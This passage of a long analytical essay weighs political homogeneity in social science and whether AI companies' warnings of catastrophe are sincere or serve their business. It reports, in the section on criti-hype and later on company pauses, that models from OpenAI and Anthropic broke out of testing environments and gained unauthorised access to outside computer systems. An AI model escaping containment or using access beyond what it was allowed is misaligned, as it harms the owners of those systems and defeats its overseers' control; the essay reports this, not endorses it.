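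Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. They had tried 883 versions in the original paper and found an effect in 88 per cent, though by a looser standard of significance. The two sides disagree about which analyses are reasonable, the same kind of choice that divided the 71 teams.

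The critics seem to have the stronger argument so far. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, the unadjusted gap was small, and the finding depends on how one classifies four teams. It is also unclear which answer a biased researcher would want. A reader commenting on the Stats and Society post points out that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for welfare.

Even if the effect is real, it need not have distorted the teams' collective answer. The original researchers warn in City Journal that a scientific consensus can itself be biased, and note that half the participants wanted looser immigration laws while fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. But on their adjusted figures, the 31 pro-immigration teams were 0.027 above the moderates and the nine anti-immigration teams were 0.057 below them. Averaged over all 71 teams, these differences come to about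 0.005, because the anti-immigration teams, though fewer, were further from the moderates. In a field with no anti-immigration researchers, nothing would have offset the pro-immigration teams' difference.

### Do politically slanted findings fail more often?

If liberal bias makes psychologists careless about results they like, findings that favour liberals should fail more often when other researchers repeat the studies. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, tested this on 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had already tried to replicate. Psychology doctoral students and a sample of the American public, both including people from across the political spectrum, rated each article's political slant. The team included researchers who expected different results, among them Jarret Crawford,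 one of Duarte's co-authors. They registered their analysis plan before working with the data, according to Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*.

Liberal findings did not replicate less often than conservative ones, but studies with a strong slant in either direction may have. According to The Psychologist, the more slanted studies were 34 per cent less likely to replicate when students rated them, but only 6 per cent less likely when the public did. Because these figures differ so much, the evidence that slant matters is tentative.

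The test counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that psychologists publish flimsy results because they like the conclusions. PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability* reports that the researchers acknowledged two limits: they could use only studies that someone had tried to replicate, and "liberal" and "conservative" are broad labels.

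Replication is also a poor test of the first two harms Duarte and colleagues describe. A replication normally uses the original measures, so the questionnaire about environmental denial might give the same result every time and its label would still be wrong. Replication also provides no information about questions that nobody has asked.

### Should politics count as diversity?

The argument for diversity as a source of criticism seems to apply to politics at least as well as to demography. Longino wants critics with different values, and people's politics is usually a better guide to their values than their sex is. Duarte and colleagues take five recommendations from a 2005 American Psychological Association report on diversity in race, gender, sexual orientation and disability and apply them to politics with little change.

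Al-Gharbi points out that one common objection to racial diversity would also defeat the case for political diversity. The objection is that black people's experiences vary so much that we can't infer anything useful about a person's perspective from their race. But conservatives vary too, and no single belief defines them all. So anyone who wants more conservative perspectives in universities cannot use this objection against people who want more black perspectives.

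Standpoint theorists argue that people with little power notice things that powerful people miss. This argument applies only partly to American conservatives, who may have little power in a sociology department but have plenty in the country as a whole.

A more serious difference is that political views, unlike sex and ethnicity, are partly responses to evidence. If a party's leaders deny a well-established finding, and scientists who know the evidence leave the party as a result, their shared politics are an effect of what they know and cannot be a rival explanation for their agreement. This argument works when the political view contains a factual claim that the field has tested. It does not work for views that no experiment can settle, such as how much inequality is acceptable, or when people held their politics before they learned the science.

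Some evidence suggests that people often form their political views before choosing a field, and choose partly on that basis. Baum and colleagues followed students at one university and found that those who arrived as liberals took more courses from Democrats, especially among advanced courses. Students moved left in nearly every subject, but the size of the shift was almost unrelated to how many of their teachers were Democrats. Undergraduates may not be a good guide to what happens during a doctorate, however.

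If conservatives are underrepresented in sociology because they are less interested in becoming sociologists, nobody has treated them unfairly. Duarte and colleagues accept that this kind of self-selection explains part of the imbalance, and that the moral case for change would be weaker if it explained all of it. But self-selection would not make the field's agreement any more informative, because people who choose a field for the same political reasons may share the same blind spots.

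Self-selection is probably not the whole explanation either. In a 2012 survey of social psychologists, 82 per cent of liberals admitted some inclination (any answer above "not at all") to favour the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates, and 43 per cent chose the middle of the scale or higher. The Washington Examiner reports a FIRE survey in which 71 per cent of academics thought a liberal would be a welcome addition to their department and 20 per cent thought a conservative would.

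Including conservatives need not reopen settled questions, though others worry that it would. Hicks's principle of good faith would admit conservatives who accept their colleagues' equal standing, and a climate department could appoint one without debating again whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. This holds when evidence settled the question, but some questions look settled only because nobody has objected.

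Duarte and colleagues give the example of stereotypes, which they say social psychologists had called inaccurate since the 1930s without testing the claim. Clark McCauley, one of the field's few declared conservatives, began rigorous tests in 1978, and later researchers found that many stereotypes were fairly accurate. This account comes mainly from Lee Jussim, one of Duarte's co-authors, so a reader might want to hear from other specialists before accepting it. But if nobody had measured the accuracy of stereotypes, the question was not settled.

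Whether recruiting conservatives would solve the problem is also uncertain. Ditto et al. (2015), in *Political Bias is Tenacious*, agree that the field has a problem and that conservatives would spot some liberal errors. But they doubt that adding non-liberals would solve it, because people of all political views too readily accept claims that suit them. In a reply published by Heterodox Academy, Duarte and colleagues grant that social psychologists may be able to keep their own biases in check, but expect a one-sided field to keep favouring left-wing conclusions as long as some of its members cannot do so.

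Diversity can make scientific agreement more trustworthy even if everyone is biased, as long as people with different biases check one another's work and are willing to concede good points. Committed partisans may not be willing, so moderates and people with little interest in politics may be more useful recruits than equal numbers of activists from each side. Peters warns that announcing who holds which views can provoke prejudice, but recruiting for political variety does not require such announcements.

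Nobody knows how much political variety is enough. Jussim et al. (2023) guess that scepticism about politicised topics begins to weaken when the left outnumbers the right by about three to one, but they stress that they have no evidence for any particular figure.

### Where shared politics matters most

A field's political imbalance matters less than whether its members' politics could affect their conclusions. Chemists are mostly Democrats, but that is unlikely to affect their measurement of a boiling point. Economists study highly political questions, but their field is among the least one-sided. The danger is greatest when a field leans heavily one way, its questions are political, and researchers have a lot of freedom in how they define and measure things. Much of sociology and anthropology fits this description, as does the part of social psychology that studies prejudice, inequality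 and conservatives. The risk can also vary between questions within a field. Climate scientists' politics is unlikely to explain their agreement that the planet is warming, but it might help to explain any agreement about which taxes to raise in response.

Agreement across parties is especially valuable on these exposed questions. Suppose a claim appeals to liberals, so that a liberal researcher would accept it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false. A conservative would accept it 50 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false. By Goldman's reasoning, the liberal's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and the conservative's multiplies them by 5. Four liberals judging independently would raise the odds about as much as one conservative. For a claim that appeals to conservatives, agreement from liberals would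 be the stronger evidence.

Disagreement between the parties is less informative. On the same figures, a conservative's rejection of the claim lowers the odds that it is true by a factor of only 1.8, because he would reject it half the time even if it were true. A party's rejection of a finding it dislikes is therefore weak evidence that the science is unsettled.

An outsider who counts party labels may overestimate how politically varied a group is. Baum and colleagues found that Republican academics who donated to politicians tended to support candidates slightly to the left of the national average. A panel with several Republican professors may therefore include nobody who would have been reluctant to accept its conclusion.

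## Warnings that run against the speaker's interest

Agreement supports a claim most when it comes from people who would have preferred to reject it, such as a Republican who accepts a finding his party dislikes or a firm that admits its product is harmful. This is called agreement against interest, the endorsement of a claim by people who stand to lose if others believe it. The idea matters to the dispute over AI because some of the best-known warnings of catastrophe come from the companies that build the technology. If these warnings cost the companies money, they are good evidence that the people giving them mean what they say, but many critics think the warnings make the companies money.

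### Confessions and biased advisers

Courts normally exclude hearsay, a report of what someone said elsewhere, because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. The US Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for statements against interest by people unavailable to testify. In the text Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students, the exception covers a statement that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it so clearly threatened their money, property or legal position.

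The US Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A man caught with cocaine confessed to transporting it and said it belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. It reasoned that even people who are not especially honest rarely incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. That is no reason to believe whatever else they say at the same time, and a liar may include a damaging truth to make the rest convincing.

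A company's warning can be mixed in the same way. It may be against the company's interest to admit that "our technology could be extremely dangerous." But that admission adds no credibility to the claim "so careful people like us should build it first," because making that claim is not against the company's interest.

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) shows that a similar logic applies to advice, using a model of a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers. Suppose a minister is 85 per cent confident that a proposed dam is a good idea, and will build it if her confidence stays above 50 per cent. A neutral adviser would oppose a good dam 20 per cent of the time and a bad one 80 per cent of the time. If he objects, her confidence falls only to 59 per cent, so she builds the dam whatever he says. An adviser who favours dams would oppose a good one 5 per cent of the time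 and a bad one 40 per cent of the time. If he objects, her confidence falls to 41 per cent and she cancels the project.

The enthusiast would let through more bad dams than the neutral adviser, but only the enthusiast's objection can change the decision-maker's mind. Calvert therefore concludes that a rational person should sometimes seek advisers who share her leaning, even if their advice is no cheaper. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

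### When a warning also sells

The strength of a company's warning as evidence of danger depends on how often the company would give the same warning about a safe product. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a firm's product is dangerous. If warnings drive customers away, the firm might warn half the time when the product is dangerous and 5 per cent of the time when it is safe. A warning is then ten times as likely if the product is dangerous, so it raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 per cent.

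But a warning may also make the product sound impressive, so the firm might warn 60 per cent of the time when the product is dangerous and 40 per cent when it is safe. A warning would then multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5, raising the probability to 14 per cent.

| What warnings do for the firm | Chance of a warning if dangerous | Chance of a warning if safe | Suspicion after a warning | Suspicion after silence |
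|---|---|---|---|---|
| They lose sales | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
| They lose some sales and win others | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| The firm warns equally often either way | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The warning in the last row provides no evidence of danger, so the outsider's suspicion stays at the 10 per cent she began with. Showing that a company profits from its warnings removes a reason to believe them, but it gives no reason to think the product is safe. A warning would be evidence of safety only if firms were *more* likely to warn about safe products than about dangerous ones.

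The calculation also assumes that the firm knows something about the danger that the outsider does not. That is reasonable for a tobacco company with unpublished research on lung cancer. It is less reasonable for AI catastrophe, because the systems that people fear most do not exist yet. A speaker's interests help an outsider judge whether he believes what he says, but not whether he is in a position to know. An executive may sincerely expect a catastrophe and be just as likely to expect one if none were coming. His warning would then add nothing, for the same reason that a blind follower's agreement with his guru doesn't.

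### What Vinsel meant by criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". People now often apply the word to AI companies, but Vinsel was mainly criticizing critics of technology who accept a seller's claim that an invention will change everything and add only that the change will be terrible.

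Part of Vinsel's complaint is that this wastes attention. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which applies his idea to AI regulation, contrasts "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology with the "actual agonies" that the real version causes. Its example is emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people are feeling. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners pointed to the harm such software was already doing. In a later essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel criticised academics who publicly condemn technological harms but choose to study inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

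None of this requires anyone to lie, but it does require the seller's claims to be inflated. People who feared the atomic bomb in 1945 accepted its makers' claims about its power, but they were not spreading hype, because those claims were true. So it matters which claims about AI are inflated. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Worry about AI systems that hack is therefore no longer wishful, but worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, still concerns something nobody has built.

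The Jacobin article, by Richard Seymour, extends Vinsel's word to company insiders. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may use "goals" as shorthand for regular patterns in its output, but he thinks those who warn of extinction treat these goals as real causes that could give rise to further goals, such as self-preservation. Whether this argument about machines is sound doesn't depend on who makes money from the warnings. It also proves less than he wants, because a pattern of output that breaks into other people's computers does damage whether or not anyone calls it a goal.

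### Four things a company might gain

Seymour does not doubt that the people giving the warnings believe them. Other critics do suspect a motive, but they differ over what it is. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) had already listed several ways in which talk of extinction might benefit technology companies, and in 2025 and 2026 critics pressed four of them:

- Warnings advertise the product's power. Seymour makes this claim, and Fortune reports that other sceptics have seen the companies' talk of danger as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful.
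- Warnings attract investors. In October 2026 Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reported a widespread suspicion that apocalyptic forecasts were a roundabout way to inflate the companies' value before they sold shares to the public.
- Warnings bring rules that burden rivals. In May 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic sought headlines with the most sensational version of what could be a legitimate concern, and that he suspected an agenda. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accused the company that October of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the regulated. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, made the same accusation in November.
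- Warnings distract from present harms. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer function.

These critics come from both the left and the right, so a shared political outlook cannot easily explain why they all think the warnings serve the companies. But they agree on little else. Sacks, for example, calls loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about". He denies only that evidence supports the scale and urgency Anthropic suggests.

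### Did the companies invent the fear?

The simplest sales charge is that executives made up the danger, or at least took it up, once they had something to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, in October 2013. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

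Alexander also relays a New Yorker account in which an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win, so Brockman evidently did not see the proposal as good marketing.

Critics made an earlier version of the charge against Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first backers. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. This is weaker evidence than Amodei's record, because Musk's fear and his commercial interests developed at about the same time. Seymour notes that fear of AI helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

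The dates make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude, but money may still have affected how often people hear about it. Joel Morganroth held his views on heart drugs before drug companies approached him, and the companies' support still made those views dominant. Investors could have done something similar for Amodei. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that he and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2021 over concerns about safety and quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. If investors like founders who talk about enormous power and enormous danger, founders who sincerely hold those views will run more of the industry than they otherwise would.

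### Reassurance pays too

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI companies' publicists do not want as many frightening statements as possible, as they would if such statements were simply good advertising. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's downsides had to meet a much higher standard than claims about how good it would be. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers soften their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private.

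Yet the same Transformer article accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", which means warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then saying that they are the responsible people who must build it before someone worse does. Both accounts can be true, because a general statement that future AI might be powerful enough to end civilisation makes a company sound important, while a report that its current model deceived a customer makes its product sound defective. A cautious outsider should therefore give more weight to warnings that are specific, recent and about the speaker's own employer.

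A public statement can include both claims that run against the speaker's interest and claims that serve it. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working to make AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He also said that the risk from present models was low, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

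Under the reasoning in *Williamson*, each of these statements has to be judged separately. Anthropic benefits if people believe that its current models are safe and that it is doing its best, so the candid statements around those remarks don't make them more credible. The forecast of extinction could help or hurt the company. The admission that it has no plan is the hardest to read as an advertisement, especially because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

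### Investors and the share sale

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock-market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WGCU puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, up 1,300 per cent. OpenAI may list in 2027.

These figures suggest that years of warnings about catastrophe did the company little financial harm. The warnings clearly did not frighten away customers or investors, but the figures do not show that they attracted them. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes the company's growth to demand for its models, particularly its programming tool Claude Code. It also reports that, before the sale, prospective investors' estimates of a fair valuation fell from as much as $2 trillion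 to about $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed investors on its finances, and fell again after technology shares dropped. One would expect these changes if investors were looking mainly at profits and the market.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance too fast for anyone to oversee. This is weak evidence of candour, because companies have a legal incentive to list risks there. Investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed than over one it concealed.

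*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that hype drives investment and that the ability to create it is unevenly distributed. Both points seem right, but optimistic hype attracts investment too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist who says he is not worried about AI catastrophe, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. To find out whether warnings raise a company's value, one would have to compare companies that differ only in how much they warn, and there are too few leading AI companies to do that.

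### Rules that burden rivals

The regulatory charge is better supported. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for a body that would test AI models before release. He compared it to the queues at an American driving-licence office. A large company could more easily afford tests with a fixed price. A test costing $10 million would have taken about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million.

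Wilcox adds that Anthropic has lobbied to limit exports of advanced chips to China, where some of its competitors are. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, and Wilcox argues that the company's suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protects that business. These positions may be wise, but they also benefit Anthropic, so its support for them is not agreement against interest.

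Other rules would mainly burden the leading companies. Zeteo describes a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Probably only the most capable models could do so much harm, and Anthropic makes some of those. Zeteo complains that the thresholds are too lenient, whereas Sacks worries that regulation would be too heavy. Stricter measures would certainly hurt the company. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, responded to Coxon's resignation by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. An executive who raises the alarm to get convenient rules therefore risks getting inconvenient ones too.

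Regulatory capture can also occur when the danger is real. A large drug manufacturer may welcome expensive safety trials because small rivals cannot afford them, and the trials may still save lives. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to have people without a stake in the outcome write the rules, but it provides little information about how dangerous AI is.

### Attention to other harms

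*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* points out that talk of long-term existential risk may let companies avoid pressing questions about copyright and surveillance. In the early drafts on emotion AI, a dramatic worry did crowd out a practical one. But the companies have not escaped such questions altogether. Wilcox mentions that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books used to train Claude.

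Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so warnings of extinction certainly attract attention. But nobody can say how many of those people would otherwise have paid attention to other issues, such as copyright. The charge of distraction also concerns a warning's effects, not its truth. Extinction would deserve some of the attention now going to other harms if it were likely within a decade, but none if it were a fantasy.

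### Pauses and a broken promise

Actions can be better evidence than statements because they usually require a greater sacrifice. After their models broke into outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had also suspended part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

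Withholding a finished product in a close race is expensive, and it is hard to explain as publicity. But the companies stopped partly because their systems had already attacked other people's computers, and carrying on as before would have brought legal and political trouble. A pause after an accident shows that a company takes that kind of accident seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the company's leaders expect human extinction.

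Amodei also called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate to slow AI progress. An agreed slowdown would hurt a leading company less than stopping alone, since its rivals would have to slow down too and it might keep its lead. Supporting one is therefore fairly weak evidence that a company is willing to sacrifice its own interests, though a company that cared only about next year's revenue would have little reason to propose it.

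However, Anthropic gave up its most demanding commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had been strong evidence of sincerity because it committed the company to putting safety before competition. Dropping it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were insincere, since people who fear a disaster may also believe that a less careful rival would cause it if they stopped. But a company seeking profit would also keep going, so outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's behaviour to tell the two motives apart.

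Some people who take the danger of AI seriously, as well as some who dismiss it, accuse Anthropic of trading on its reputation for safety. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* reports that, the day before the share sale, several leading campaigners against AI catastrophe accused the company of exploiting that reputation for commercial and political ends. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the warnings were a joint sales campaign, these campaigners' attack on the main seller just as investors were deciding whether to buy would be strange.

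### Who is speaking

The objection from self-interest applies most strongly to executives. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, and their combined stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Warnings may lower that value by provoking regulation or raise it by impressing investors, and an outsider cannot tell which effect is larger. An executive's warning therefore belongs near the second row of the table, where a 10 per cent suspicion rises to 14 per cent. An executive's assurance that AI is safe deserves no more trust, because the same money is at stake.

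Employees who own shares have a similar interest on a smaller scale. The listing made thousands of people at Anthropic millionaires on paper. Their general forecasts are little better as evidence than their employers', but their criticisms of the company are stronger evidence, because speaking up could harm both their careers and the value of their shares. Speaking up is less risky if the employer doesn't object. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, and if he is right, Hubinger took less of a risk than he seemed to.

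People who gave something up to speak give the clearest testimony against interest. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Alexander lists him among experts who aren't affiliated with a big company, but that was true only after he resigned. Hinton was 75, so he gave up less of a career than a young researcher would have.

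Daniel Kokotajlo faced a more definite cost. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His expected loss matters here, whether or not he lost the shares, because someone who thought the danger was only a useful story would have signed.

Coxon's case is more mixed. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He could have kept quiet until November, the month of the listing, collected the shares and then said the same things. But he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a financial interest in the industry's success. He had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too, so he was probably not trying to protect those shares.

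He was also milder with Mills than in his public posts. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that he was worried about what pressure would do later. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere and that his colleagues really are afraid, since he heard them say so. It is much weaker evidence that their fear is justified, because although he is a mathematician who knows a lot about language models from working on training them, he, like everyone else, has not seen a superintelligence.

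Speaking out can bring rewards other than money. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon all gained a much larger audience, and Wilcox cites reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Kokotajlo later founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and such organisations mostly depend on donors who already think the danger is serious. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (Transformer's own main funder) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. A researcher at one of these groups who decided that the danger was small might lose their salary and many friends. Critics also gain readers, invitations and research posts through their scepticism.

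These rewards weaken the evidence but do not reverse it. A person who gives up shares worth millions for a modest salary and some fame is still probably telling the truth about what he believes. The rewards matter more once he has settled into the new job, because changing his mind would then put them at risk, so his first public warning is better evidence than later ones.

University researchers without company money have the least to gain from making AI companies look powerful. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at leading conferences, most of whom he describes as academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Academics may still exaggerate the importance of their field, and danger can attract grants, but they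 have no shares whose price depends on how dangerous AI seems.

He also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. If he is right, the pattern differs sharply from research on passive smoking, where 94 per cent of reviews by people with tobacco-industry ties found no harm, compared with 13 per cent of other reviews. But Alexander supports the claim with the survey and a list of well-known individuals, not with a direct comparison of company and university researchers. His evidence shows only that commercial interest cannot explain all the worry about AI catastrophe. The suspicion that the warnings are salesmanship is a good reason to discount what executives say, but a weaker reason to discount their employees' forecasts. It gives little reason to doubt people who gave something up to speak out, and almost none to doubt academics with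 nothing to sell.

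## Who worries about AI catastrophe

Academics with nothing to sell may still have teachers, donors and friends in common, and any of these could explain why they agree. How far this applies varies among the people who worry about AI catastrophe. AI safety researchers, effective altruists and rationalists form a fairly close community, parts of which have discussed the danger for about 25 years. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists want to reason better, and many meet through the web forum LessWrong. A much looser collection of scientists and public figures outside this core, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of catastrophe more recently. Their agreement with the core is good evidence that the danger is real if they reached their view separately, but it adds little if they took their view from the core.

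### A young, mostly male core

Effective altruists and LessWrong readers both survey themselves. The table gives results for 2024.

| | Effective altruists | LessWrong readers |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 2,078 | 279 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| Women | 26% | 12% |
| White | 75% | 82% |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |

The survey respondents are volunteers, and fewer take part than before. LessWrong's survey had 3,083 responses in 2016, and the organiser of the 2024 survey says he publicised it less than the year before. Neither movement has a membership list, so nobody can check how typical the respondents are. People who are less involved probably answer less often.

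About 30 per cent of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Most effective altruists place themselves on the political left. Half the LessWrong readers live in the United States, and 58 per cent work in or study computing. Of these readers, 62 per cent leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results, and only 8 per cent towards an ethics of duties.

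A critic who blames the community's alarm on its make-up has to say which of these features would cause it. Sex is an unlikely cause, because in the surveys of scientists and the American public described earlier, white men tended to see less danger in technology than white women did, so a mostly white and male group should be less worried than average. Consequentialism might explain why someone who thinks extinction has a 2 per cent chance would devote a career to preventing it, but not why they think the chance is 2 per cent. A background in computing is a more plausible source of error, since programmers may overrate what software can do, but it also gives them relevant knowledge.

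Many of the people in these surveys don't work on AI. Surveys of specialists are smaller. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend.

### Jobs, donors and cities

Specialists share more than demographic traits. Transformer reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 22 per cent of respondents said the fan fiction had brought them to the site. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, his essays on reasoning and AI. Any readers who simply accepted what he wrote are like the followers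 of Goldman's guru, and their agreement with him is not additional evidence that he is right.

Newcomers often train through programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with established researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Graduates then find work at AI companies or a few non-profits, and people move easily between the two. For example, the founder and several researchers of METR, which tests the most advanced AI models, came from AI companies. METR has also hired from organisations that fund or recruit effective altruists. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano is now head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's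 best-known donor.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Transformer's figure of $205 million for Coefficient Giving's recent grants dates from around then, so the total will have grown. Other donors with ties to effective altruism also support the training programmes. Governments have become important funders too, especially since 2023. An unofficial tally of individual grants between 2005 and mid-2026 comes to about $764 million, of which at least $309 million came from public bodies in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia. The tally leaves out some private giving, so it probably overstates governments' share, but the field no longer depends entirely on a handful of philanthropists.

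Donors may affect which dangers people study more than whether people believe in danger. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods. If these critics are right, funding is producing the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled with drug companies.

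The two main centres are London and the San Francisco Bay Area. *EA Survey 2024* shows that London's share of effective altruists has held steady, while the Bay Area's has fallen and Washington's has grown. Transformer describes AI safety researchers whose colleagues, funders, close friends and partners may all work in the same few buildings, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth.

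In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 73 per cent of respondents said that meeting others from the community was not part of their everyday lives, and 84 per cent had never had a relationship with anyone they met through it. But the readers who do have these ties probably include many of those who run the organisations and write the papers.

### Forums in place of journals

Much of the core's research appears on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum before it reaches a journal, if it ever does. There are good reasons for this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the best AI models have changed. The forums also host detailed discussions that are hard to find elsewhere. Researchers outside universities gave weaker reasons when David Krueger, a professor at the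 University of Montreal, asked why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write academic papers, or were too busy and did not want to publish there.

Longino would approve of the public criticism on these forums but might object to how people become members. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Any journal needs a way to keep out bad papers, but a critic who thinks the whole subject rests on a mistake will find it harder than a sympathiser to earn the trust of people who have spent their careers on it.

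Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how the community grows. They mainly argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They looked at four activities: advising people on careers and running web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computing student who joins a group to discuss ethics, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there, takes a job at an AI company because of the book, and spends her evenings reading papers on the community's forums.

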